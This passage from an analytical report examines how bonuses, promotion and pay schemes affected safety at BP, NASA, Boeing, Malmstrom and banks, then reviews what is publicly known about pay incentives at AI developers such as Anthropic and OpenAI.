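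One root cause the Board identified was that senior executives measured and rewarded personal safety without giving process safety the same emphasis. It also listed budget cuts, weak oversight by BP's directors, poor reporting of bad news, and a tower without adequate instruments or automatic controls. It did not list anyone skipping a step on the morning of the accident to earn a bonus. According to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007), BP disagreed with parts of the findings but did not elaborate.

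A second inquiry, by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), looked at all five of BP's US refineries. The panel is usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, the former secretary of state James Baker. *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez, 2011) recounts that the panel interviewed staff, visited refineries, ran a survey and read documents. Izundu quotes the panel's conclusion that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel's remit did not include determining the root causes of the explosion, so its conclusion supports the claim that injury rates misled BP, but not that they caused the accident.

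### Columbia and the date for Node 2

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. About a minute after launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing. NASA staff noticed the strike on film the day after launch, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*, so managers had two weeks to take it seriously.

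In this case the reward was NASA's standing with its funders, not a bonus. The World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet, reproduces the board's explanation that the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation". The agency had to show that it could keep to its schedule and budget, or risk having construction of the International Space Station end at a much smaller size than it wanted. The test was a launch in February 2004 carrying Node 2, a section of the station. NASA's new management saw an on-time launch as an endorsement of its approach, and dismissed suggestions that the date would be hard to meet.

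A few months before Columbia's last flight, foam from the same part of the tank had struck another shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Node 2 goal encouraged managers to keep flying after that strike. During Columbia's own flight, engineers worried about the wing, but managers gave more weight to their belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle and to the need to stay on schedule. As before Challenger, the engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe. This burden of proof helps anyone who wants to keep to the schedule, because a lack of evidence becomes a reason to continue.

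Over nearly seven months, the board examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, according to its *Executive Summary*. The board's chair, Admiral Gehman, said that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while every worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). Gehman attributed this to a complete miscommunication, but some managers may also have denied the pressure because they had applied it. An auditor who interviewed only managers would have heard no reports of schedule pressure.

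The board described the deadline as "artificial" and the pressure it created as intense. But the earlier foam strike had done no serious harm, which also gave managers a reason to keep flying. If they believed that foam was harmless, they would have kept flying without any deadline, though pressure to meet the deadline might itself have led them to believe it. The board identified both influences, and the decision to fly is consistent with either, so its evidence that the pressure existed is stronger than its evidence of how much the pressure mattered.

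### A million dollars off each aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, new software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, acted on faulty data. The Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

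The investigations found that Boeing had a financial incentive to avoid a simulator training requirement for the 737 MAX. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, its US launch customer. Under a passage quoted by AirInsight, Boeing would owe Southwest a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX delivered if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Boeing was also promising other airlines that their pilots could switch to the MAX without extensive simulator training.

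Boeing could have earned the full price under the clause honestly, by building an aircraft so similar to the old one that simulator training would have added nothing. But it would also earn the full price if the FAA never understood how different the new aircraft was. According to HeraldNet's *Panel blasts Boeing, FAA for ‘horrific culmination’ of failures*, the investigators concluded that Boeing wanted to keep details of MCAS from the FAA so that the agency would not require more training. Within hours of winning approval for a redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

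Some Boeing employees who might have objected had divided loyalties, because they also checked aircraft systems on the FAA's behalf. Four of them knew that a pilot had been slow to respond to an MCAS malfunction, although federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Investigators found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA. Another raised concerns in 2016 about MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down, but those concerns never reached the agency. Boeing changed neither the design nor the pilot training to deal with slow responses, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

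A signed contract is some of the strongest evidence of a reward. It states an amount and a condition, and Boeing agreed to this one years before the crashes. But the contract doesn't show how the company's interest became an employee's interest, because an engineer doesn't personally lose $1 million when an airline gets a discount. To establish that link, an investigator would need the engineer's performance goals, or some record of what happened to colleagues who argued for more training.

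The House investigators wrote that the crashes were "not the result of a singular failure", as Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*. *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, in Plane & Pilot, reproduces themes from the investigation, starting with production pressure, followed by faulty assumptions about design and about how pilots would react. An engineer who sincerely expected pilots to react in time would have seen little need for simulator training, regardless of the contract.

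### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Launch officers responsible for nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana took a monthly knowledge test with a pass mark of 90%, according to Raatz in *Air Force, Global Strike Command taking aggressive action*. The head of the Air Force and the general in charge of the missile force blamed the cheating scandal there on a culture in which officers saw perfect scores as the only way to get promoted, ABC News reported in *9 Air Force Commanders Fired for Cheating Scandal* (2014).

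A ring of four officers led the cheating, which may have begun as early as November 2011 and lasted two years. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives the investigators' breakdown of 79 officers:

- 28 both sent and received answers, and four only sent them.
- Nine asked for answers and got them, and three asked for test information and didn't.
- 30 received information about a test.
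- Five knew about the cheating and didn't report it.

Press counts of the implicated officers differ because the number grew during the inquiry. It eventually reached 100, though investigators could not substantiate the allegations against nine of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up*. Malmstrom had about 200 launch officers, so roughly half came under suspicion.

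In this case, staff training, evaluation and promotion failed together. A monthly test is useful to trainers because it shows them what people don't know. Once commanders use the scores to rank people, revealing a gap in knowledge damages an officer's career, so officers have a reason to hide their gaps. If enough of them do, nearly everyone scores close to 100%, and an honest 93% looks poor. The next officer then has more reason to cheat, as in the contest among Ines's fellow release leads, while the trainers see excellent scores and nothing to correct. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force's investigators found "the separation between training and evaluation" had been "lost".

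Commanders contributed to the cheating, though the investigators concluded that none of them took part in its specific forms or knew about them. Leaders had pressed young officers for high scores while tacitly condoning ways to "take care of" those who might fall short, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Report links Air Force cheating to flawed leadership* (2014). The Air Force removed nine commanders and let the head of the wing resign.

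Of the four cases, this one links reward and shortcut most directly, because the people who cheated were also the ones hoping for promotion. Messages on the officers' phones prove what they did, but their motive is less certain. The evidence for it is largely what officers told their leaders, such as the complaints of "undue stress and fear" that Garamone recorded in *Air Force officials address systemic problems in ICBM force*, and people caught cheating have a reason to blame the system. Promotion records could show whether officers with perfect scores advanced faster, although a false belief that they did would tempt people just as much.

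### What the accidents leave out

The four failures each had a faulty reward behind them, but investigators can't tell whether the reward raised the risk without examining similar organisations that had the same rewards and no accident. They seldom do this, because they are called in when something has gone wrong.

Suppose an industry has 100 companies, and five have serious accidents. Investigators find that four of the five paid a bonus for speed. The invented figures below show two industries where this would be true.

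| | Companies | Accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry A, with the bonus | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Industry A, without it | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Industry B, with the bonus | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| Industry B, without it | 50 | 1 | 2% |

In industry A the bonus makes no difference to accident risk, while in industry B companies that pay it have four times the risk of those that don't. The accident reports would look the same in both industries, because the industries differ only in how many companies paid the bonus and had no accident.

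Rewards for speed, low cost or high scores are common, so many accidents will happen at organisations that use them, even if the rewards are harmless. In that case, if 80% of organisations use such rewards, there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that four randomly chosen accidents all happened at organisations that use them. Writers on this subject are also likely to choose cases because the reports discuss rewards, which makes the pattern even weaker evidence that rewards cause accidents.

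The investigations are also not fully independent of each other. The Chemical Safety Board deliberately modelled its Texas City inquiry on the Columbia board's, which looked for organisational causes as well as technical ones. This was reasonable, because investigators who stop at the operator who misread a gauge will never examine the bonus plan. But two teams that look for the same kind of cause are more likely to find it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

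### Warnings that look clearer afterwards

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. Eight days before the explosion, a business plan at Texas City included a warning that the refinery would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". This roughly matched the site's record, since 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years, an average of 1.15 every 18 months. Such a forecast is terrible to find in a business plan, but it looks like a prophecy only in hindsight, because it gave no sign that March would be more dangerous than usual.

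Large archives make the problem worse. If only one document in a thousand contained a complaint about pressure, investigators who read 30,000 documents would still have 30 complaints to quote.

People who didn't know the outcome sometimes saw nothing wrong. In April 2013, while officers at Malmstrom were cheating, the Air Force received a report on its nuclear mission. General Welsh, the Air Force chief, wrote that its author viewed performance positively and gave no sign of "a larger, hidden problem", according to PBS. His spokeswoman later said he had understood the report to be mainly about organisation, not personnel and attitudes. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership* noted that the cheating might have stayed hidden if investigators hadn't been looking into drug use.

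BP's bonus weights, its falling closure rate and the Southwest contract all date from before the accidents, so nobody shaped them to fit the outcome, even if investigators chose which to highlight. Statements by NASA's workers and managers about pressure are more open to doubt because they were made after seven colleagues had died. An auditor who works before any accident has an advantage over accident investigators because she doesn't know which release will fail, so she has to read all the records with equal care.

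### The same rewards without the accident

The cases contain a few comparisons, though nobody designed them as tests. The Baker Panel found serious departures from safe practice, and apparent complacency about the risk, at each of BP's five US refineries, but only Texas City had this explosion. So the management failings they shared were not enough to cause a disaster at every refinery, at least by 2005. Local managers also had some room to resist. When BP ordered a 25% cost cut in 1999, the head of one refinery considered it unsafe and refused to make the full cut, while Texas City came close to the target.

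Air Force reviewers visited Malmstrom and the two other missile wings, interviewed 835 airmen and surveyed another 1,800, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015). The investigation found that cheating was confined to Malmstrom, as NBC News reported in *Air Force Fires Nine Commanders in Nuclear Cheating Scandal*. If the other wings valued perfect scores just as highly, the reward alone doesn't explain the cheating, and something at Malmstrom, perhaps the ring of four, must have set it off. But investigators found the evidence at Malmstrom by chance, on phones seized in a drug inquiry, so cheating at the other wings may have gone undetected.

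In 2006, three years after the Columbia accident, NASA was again under pressure to fly, this time to finish the space station by 2010, according to *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*. It had again delivered a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site before finishing the safety tests. Discovery flew safely that July. Like Ines's clean launches, that flight is little evidence that the shortcut was safe. An investigator would have found much the same schedule pressure as before Columbia, but there was no accident board because nothing went wrong.

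The four cases show how pay, promotion and training can undermine safety. At Texas City, executives who might have intervened took reassurance from a measure that couldn't register the main hazard. Officers at Malmstrom cheated on a training test because they thought their promotions depended on the result. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a problem can arise in a particular way, and an auditor can then look for the same pattern elsewhere. But no number of accident reports can show how often it occurs, because that requires a count of the organisations where the reward was present and staff did the work properly anyway.

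BP may once have had the records for a small version of that count. Texas City's closure rate fell after the measure was removed from its bonus formula in 2003. If the rate held steady at another BP refinery that kept the measure in its formula and went through the same budget cuts, the formula change is the more likely cause of the fall. The budget cuts are more likely if the rate fell there too.

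## What happened when output or safety was tied to pay

Banking provides the comparison that BP's refineries might have allowed, between people with a reward and similar people without it. In 2005, one of the largest US commercial banks put about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division on a volume bonus and left the rest on fixed salaries. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examines what changed, using more than 30,000 loan applications handled by over 130 officers.

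### Loan officers on commission

Under the new plan, officers earned 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the dollars lent, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on how fast the officer reached a decision. Management hoped officers would seek out new customers. As a safeguard, it excluded officers from the plan if reviewers later judged more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory.

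The bonus did not measurably increase the number or quality of applications, so officers raised their scores by approving more of the applications they received. The number of loans rose by 31% and their average size by 15%. In the bonus group, 17% of approved loans were larger than the customer had asked for, compared with 3.5% in the comparison group. Of the salaried officers' loans in 2005, 4.3% were at least 90 days overdue within a year. The bonus raised this default rate by 1.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 28% (the paper's abstract gives 24%).

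Together, these estimates imply that where salaried officers would have made 1,000 loans with 43 defaults, officers on the bonus made 1,310 loans with about 72 defaults.

The extra risk did not show in the files, where the approved customers had credit scores much like those in the comparison group, and the bank charged them similar interest rates. The researchers concluded that officers in the bonus group had stopped using "soft information", meaning what they learn from interviewing a business owner and can't easily put on a form. In that group's approvals, outside credit scores counted for nearly twice as much, and the officers' own risk ratings, which partly reflect such impressions, counted for about two-thirds less. A statistical model built on the 2004 loans still predicted which of the salaried officers' loans would default, but no longer did so for the bonus group's.

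The bank had two safeguards that might have prevented this. One was the 5% limit on unsatisfactory approvals. The other was a credit committee in each branch, where the loan officers sat with a branch manager whose pay depended on good credit decisions and not on the officers' bonuses. Neither stopped the rise in defaults, perhaps because both relied on files that looked as good as ever. The risk-management department tracked results every month and noticed that defaults were higher than expected. In early 2006 it recommended ending the plan, and the bank put everyone back on a salary.

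The study's main weakness is that the bank did not choose the bonus group at random. It chose the officers whose records were in one of two personnel databases left over from a merger. The groups looked alike in 2004, but something else could have affected one set of branches in 2005. More defaults also don't prove that the bank lost money, because it made more loans too. But the bank had not decided to take more risk, and it did not charge customers for the risk it took.

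### How far a loan resembles a launch

Lending is a useful comparison because the person who approves a loan is rewarded immediately, while the failure appears months later, if at all. That person also knows things that aren't in the file. Similarly, suppose Ines's lead biologist thinks the model refused some requests only because the testers worded them clumsily, but the test report lists all 24 scenarios as clean. A launch bonus gives Ines a reason to rely on the report and not ask the biologist.

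The two cases differ most in how easily anyone can count failures. A simple comparison needs about 5,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 4.3% to 5.5%, at the usual 5% significance level. A large bank makes thousands of loans, but a developer that launches one model a quarter would need 1,250 years to reach 5,000 launches. Ines's company therefore can't use the monthly monitoring that rescued the bank, at least for serious failures.

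A bank also finds out about a default without anyone reporting it, because the payments stop. It then bears much of the loss, as this bank did by keeping all the loans on its own books. An AI developer may never find out when someone gets past its model's refusals, and the people harmed may have no connection with the company.

### Delaying the bonus, or taking it back

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) describes an experiment that assigned pay schemes at random. The researchers recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience, to judge real loan applications that a lender had already processed. They knew how the lender's loans had turned out, so they could base officers' pay on those outcomes. In each session, an officer judged six applications under one of several pay schemes.

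- The baseline scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that the customer repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining.
- The strict scheme rewarded good approvals and took away 100 rupees for each approved loan that defaulted.
- The volume scheme paid a bonus for every approval, whatever happened to the loan.

The volume scheme raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points from a baseline of 71%, and cut profit per loan by up to 5% of the typical loan size. The strict scheme made officers about 11 points less likely to approve a loan that would default, while their total approvals fell by less than 4 points. Profit per loan rose by $149 to $176. So a bonus can improve judgement if it depends on the decision's outcome and that outcome is already known.

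Officers on the volume scheme also gave applications better risk ratings, by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the main results. They had no financial reason to do this, since the ratings did not affect their pay and the researchers had promised that staff would never review the ratings. Cole and colleagues could not tell whether these officers looked less carefully at the applications, wanted their ratings to match their approvals, or persuaded themselves that the loans were good. Whatever the explanation, this is a problem for auditors, because a low risk rating from someone with a launch bonus may itself be an effect of the bonus.

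The experiment also tested delayed pay. In some sessions, officers who wanted to review a customer's file more thoroughly had to pay 3 rupees for each extra section. Under the strict scheme, they bought about 1.2 more sections per application than under the baseline when they were paid immediately, but about half a section fewer when they were paid 90 days later. Delay also seems to have weakened the effect of the volume bonus, since loans approved under it were more profitable when the bonus came late, but this evidence is only suggestive.

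Delaying a bonus can therefore help or harm, depending on what the bonus rewards. Delay would weaken the incentive to launch by Friday, but also the incentive to find faults in a safeguard. The experiment made officers wait for their pay, but it did not test the other feature of deferred pay, which is that a company can withhold the money after staff earn it and before they receive it.

Deferring Ines's launch bonus would do little to change her incentive to launch on Thursday. Suppose her company held the $50,000 for three years and cancelled it if the model failed. With a 1% chance of failure, she could still expect $49,500 from launching on Thursday and nothing from missing the quarter. Deferral would change her choice only if she could also earn the bonus by waiting, or if she would lose more than this bonus in a failure.

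A clawback does put other money at risk, because the company takes back pay it has already handed over. Cole and colleagues imitated one by giving some officers 200 rupees (about $4.50) at the start of a session, which they could lose through bad decisions. Those officers examined the files slightly more closely and approved slightly fewer loans, but neither difference was statistically significant. The test covered only 163 sessions and a very small sum, so the threat of losing a year's pay might still have an effect.

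The officers in this experiment lent no money and had no customers to interview. The American bank made real loans but did not assign pay at random. Because neither study has the other's weakness, their agreement about volume bonuses is more convincing than either result alone. The evidence on clawbacks comes only from the experiment and is much weaker.

### Injuries at firms that just meet their forecasts

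Defaults are financial losses. For bodily harm, the best comparison is *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017), a study of companies under pressure to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts. Investors can punish even a tiny miss. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Caskey and Ozel recall that eBay's shares fell 22% when it missed a forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent.

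Researchers matched company accounts with injury records from individual shops and factories between 2002 and 2011. The sample had 868 firms and 35,350 observations, each covering one workplace for one year, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). Firms that met or narrowly beat their earnings forecast had an injury rate about 12% higher than the others. OHS Insider, a trade publication, puts this at about one worker in 24, compared with one in 27.

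The comparison group included firms that missed their forecasts as well as firms that beat them comfortably, which makes it harder to argue that struggling companies are simply more dangerous. Among the firms that barely met their forecasts, injuries were also higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and where each employee produced more. Both findings fit the idea that managers met their forecasts partly by neglecting safety.

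But the study was not an experiment, and managers who habitually only just meet their forecasts may run dangerous workplaces for other reasons. The researchers also measured pressure on the company, not any manager's bonus, so, as with Boeing's contract with Southwest, the evidence doesn't connect the company's interest to an individual's. The most useful detail may be that the link was weaker where injuries were harder for managers to ignore: in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

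### Paying for a low injury rate

If rewards for output can make harm more likely, an obvious remedy is to reward safety too. Many companies do, usually by paying staff when records show few injuries. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimated that 22% of US manufacturers had such a scheme in 2010. About 14% rewarded particular behaviour, such as reporting a hazard.

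Workers can earn an injury-rate bonus by avoiding injuries or by not reporting them. Suppose 50 workers are hurt each year and 40 of them report it. If a new bonus persuades 20 of those 40 to keep quiet, recorded injuries fall by half even though 50 workers are still hurt, and the company loses the chance to learn what caused 20 of the injuries. A team bonus adds pressure from colleagues, because one report can cost everyone the money.

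Many people suspect that rewards for low injury rates discourage workers from reporting injuries, but the evidence is weak. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed said these rewards may have that effect. Among 26 studies of workplace safety, GAO found only two that had tested whether a safety reward affected reporting. One looked at rewards for low injury rates and the other at rewards for behaviour, and neither found an effect. Both relied on workers' beliefs about reporting, so they don't settle the question.

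For *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999), Pransky and colleagues surveyed workers and interviewed managers at three industrial sites. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but over 85% had work-related symptoms. Many of those symptoms may have been trivial, but 30% of the workers had lost time or needed restrictions on their work, at least six times the share who had reported anything. The researchers thought that safety bonuses had an indirect but significant influence on under-reporting, partly because managers wanted to reach a goal of zero reported injuries. However, they had no similar sites without bonuses for comparison, and acknowledged that they would need some to be sure.

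In *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) compared injury reporting on building sites with different policies and found mixed results. They surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters in Illinois and Missouri about their current sites. On sites that disciplined injured workers, 24% of the apprentices said that people reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with 48% elsewhere. On sites that rewarded workers for having no injuries, the figure was 56%, compared with 45% elsewhere. Rewards for supervisors made no difference.

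Punishment was associated with less reporting, and prizes with slightly more. One apprentice did describe prizes discouraging reporting: "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." But another thought prizes made people try harder to be safe. The survey recorded impressions at a single point in time. Better-run sites may also be more likely to offer prizes, which could hide some harm caused by the prizes.

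Other surveys suggest that the bonus is only one reason for silence. ENR's *Construction Injuries Still Are Under-Reported* reports that 27% of 135 plumbers and pipefitters had at some time left an injury unreported. Some feared losing a safety reward, but 72% of those who had kept quiet said the injury was too small to report. *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement* (Probst, 2015) looked for causes in how supervisors enforce safety and in the wider organisation, not in bonuses. An auditor should first find out what happened to the last few people who reported a problem, and then ask what the company pays for a clean record.

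### A record year at Transocean

Even if every injury were reported, a bonus based on injury rates would hardly reflect rare disasters, as Texas City had already shown. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of whom worked for Transocean. In its proxy statement the following year, the company called 2010 its best year ever for safety, based on the rate and potential severity of incidents, and it paid its executives part of their safety bonus. After public criticism, the executives gave that money to a memorial fund for the victims' families.

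This result didn't require anyone to hide an injury, because in a workforce of many thousands, a fall in minor accidents can easily outweigh one explosion. In *Risky Rewards* (2015), the sociologists Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen criticised bonus plans in hazardous industries for relying on injury rates, and argued that companies need separate measures for major hazards. An AI developer would repeat Transocean's mistake if it based a safety bonus on the number of user complaints, since thousands of mildly wrong answers would hide one successful request for help with a pathogen.

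### Feedback and protected reports

Companies can also reward what people do about a hazard without waiting for an accident. Dov Zohar, an organisational psychologist, tried this with supervisors in an experiment published in 2002. He gave them regular feedback on how often they talked with their workers about safety, and managers higher up saw the same figures. According to Kath, Magley and Marmet (2009), workers used earplugs more and had fewer minor injuries, and both improvements were largely intact five months later.

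The rise in earplug use is more persuasive than the fall in recorded injuries, because anyone can see whether a worker is wearing earplugs, while the fall in injuries might partly reflect fewer reports. The experiment covered everyday hazards, so it isn't evidence that such conversations prevent disasters. But it changed supervisors' behaviour through attention from their own managers instead of a cash bonus. Similarly, in a 2002 study by Hinze included in GAO's review, rewards for safe behaviour were associated with lower injury rates, but rewards for low injury rates were not.

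US aviation offers some protection from punishment to people who report their mistakes. Pilots and others can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. For most people who report, this protection is probably worth more than a small reward such as a gift card.

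Every American pilot has had the same protection for reporting for decades, so there is no comparison group. Flying has become much safer over that time, but better aircraft and training also contributed, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports. The carpenters' answers are slightly more direct evidence that punishment discourages reporting, though they can't prove that ending punishment would double the number of reports.

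### New bonuses at Boeing and Microsoft

Two large companies gave safety or security more weight in pay after public failures. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, Boeing announced that safety and quality would determine 60% of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft business. Previously, financial results had determined 75%, and operational goals, including safety and quality, the other 25%. In May 2024, after a US government review board criticised its security culture, Microsoft said that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plans. It later made security part of every employee's performance review.

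The announcements show what the companies now want to reward, not whether the new rewards work. It would also be hard to separate the effect of pay from other changes. The Federal Aviation Administration capped 737 production and increased its inspections in the same year, so slower production or closer oversight could explain any later improvement in Boeing's quality. Microsoft changed its reviews for all employees at once, so nobody remained on the old terms for comparison.

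The share of a bonus tied to safety matters less than what the company measures. Boeing's 60% is six times safety's share of BP's bonus plan at Texas City, but a large bonus for the wrong measure would make the problem worse. Rewarding progress on a security plan can be abused in a different way, because staff can mark a milestone complete before the work protects anyone.

### Which measures held up

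Paying for outcomes worked best when failures were common, appeared quickly, and were recorded without relying on the person who would lose pay because of them. Loan defaults meet all three conditions. In the Indian experiment, more than 90% of the lender's defaults occurred within five months, so a bank would know roughly how long to wait before paying a bonus. Injuries are common and appear quickly, but somebody has to report them. Serious failures of an AI model may meet none of these conditions, so a long period without one is a poor basis for a safety bonus.

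Actions are easier to reward because a company can check them before anything goes wrong. Zohar's work with supervisors is the best evidence for this, though what he improved was simple and easy to see. A safety test is harder to judge. The American bank reviewed the quality of its officers' approvals and still missed the change in what they were ignoring. A developer that paid for completed tests could get forty completed scenarios in which nobody had tried very hard to make the model fail. An independent reviewer would have to judge the quality of the testing, with access to the testers as well as their paperwork.

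Reports are useful information, but they become unreliable when people are rewarded for how many or how few there are. If Ines's colleagues file ten safety objections one quarter and two the next, the models may have improved, or the people who objected may have regretted it and stopped. A bonus for having few open objections at launch would have the same flaw as a bonus for few injuries, because staff could earn it by keeping quiet. An auditor who finds such a bonus should treat a low count as a reason to talk to the biologists.

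## What is known about rewards inside AI developers

Researchers could measure how a bonus affected the American bank's lending because they had the pay plan, the loan files and the defaults. Outsiders have no comparable records for any AI developer, only a share prospectus, some leaked contracts, two fairly frank accounts of one bad launch, and a lot of testimony from staff, much of it anonymous. This evidence comes in four grades.

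- A *company document* is the best evidence of a reward's terms, although companies write documents with investors and lawyers in mind.
- A *named witness* puts a reputation behind an account, but may have a grievance or may have seen only part of what happened.
- An *anonymous report* relays what unnamed staff told or leaked to a journalist. Readers can't tell whether ten sources come from ten teams or from one.
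- An *inference* is a conclusion that somebody draws without direct evidence.

The grades below cover only what is known about each reward. In almost every case, any claim that the reward led someone to take an unsafe shortcut is an inference.

| Reward | What is public | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' shares at Anthropic | Awards depend on staying and on the stock-market listing | Company document |
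| Earned shares at OpenAI | Until 2024, leavers risked losing them if they refused to sign away the right to criticise | Company document |
| New hires' shares at OpenAI | No minimum stay since December 2025 | Anonymous report |
| Meeting usage goals at OpenAI | A goal of 5% more daily users by the end of 2025 | Anonymous report |
| Meeting launch dates at OpenAI | Staff had days to test models, not months | Anonymous report |
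| Praise | Colleagues celebrate model builders more than those who urge caution | Named witness |
| Freedom from punishment | Three safety researchers dispute OpenAI's reasons for firing them | Named witness |
| Promotion | Nothing solid | None |

### What Anthropic's executives must do for their shares

Anthropic had to disclose its top executives' pay when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received $17.96 million for 2025, of which $654,167 was salary, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Most of the rest came as share options and restricted stock units, which become shares once the holder meets certain conditions.

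Amodei's 2025 units vest, or become his own, in stages from February 2026, but only once the registration of the share sale has taken effect. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports similar conditions for Anthropic's 2026 awards. The executive must keep working for the company, and the registration must take effect. Anthropic classes the registration requirement as a performance condition, so this condition rewards executives for taking the company public.

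At the end of 2025, Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each held 1,717,000 unvested units worth about $30.3 million. Both therefore had a reason to avoid anything that might delay the listing. Either a public safety failure or a long pause in releases could have delayed it, so the award didn't clearly encourage speed or caution. In principle, it also gave them a reason to keep bad news quiet until the shares were on sale. Nobody has produced evidence that either of them did so, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, notes that the prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

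The shares began trading in November 2026, so that reward no longer applies. The remaining reward is the value of the shares, which depends on much besides safety. Nolan puts the company's market value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and close to $1 trillion little more than a week later. With swings that large, an executive would hardly notice the financial effect of one unfinished test unless it led to a disaster.

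Press accounts of the filing mention no safety measure or clawback in these awards, though a summary could easily omit either. Nasdaq, which lists the shares, requires companies to have a clawback policy, but the rule covers only pay that depended on financial results the company later had to correct. A release that hurt people wouldn't trigger it if the accounts were accurate.

The stated aims of the share awards are to keep leaders at the company and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit. But as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company warned investors that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit's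 *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports.

Some arrangements counter the incentives that shares create. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The founders have promised to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. That weakens their financial incentive, although a donor may still want more money to give away.

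An auditor would want to know whether the safety committee can cut or delay an award after a failure. If it can't, the directors who oversee safety may have no influence over what executives earn. An auditor would also want to check the severance terms. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give the Amodeis up to 24 months' salary, and faster vesting of some shares, if they lose their jobs in specified circumstances. Depending on what those circumstances are, the agreement could protect an executive who held back a profitable model or one who released a dangerous one.

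### Shares at stake for criticism

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, and that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Vox then published extracts from the documents, so the terms are not in serious doubt. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose equity he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

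Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the provision existed and said he hadn't known about it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the provision and released most former staff from the promise not to criticise it.

The contracts threatened clawback for speaking, whereas the clawbacks discussed for bankers punish bad decisions. A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, and nobody can count the warnings that former staff decided not to give. Former staff who saw a shortcut are among the few witnesses to it, and these terms gave them a large financial reason to say nothing, though the contracts don't prove that anyone at OpenAI skipped a test.

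OpenAI later abolished a rule that new hires must stay six months before any shares vest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. It had already cut the period from twelve months to six that April. The reported aim was to ease new employees' fear of being laid off before they received any shares, not to pay people to be less careful, as "risk-taking" might suggest. The report describes no change to a safety rule.

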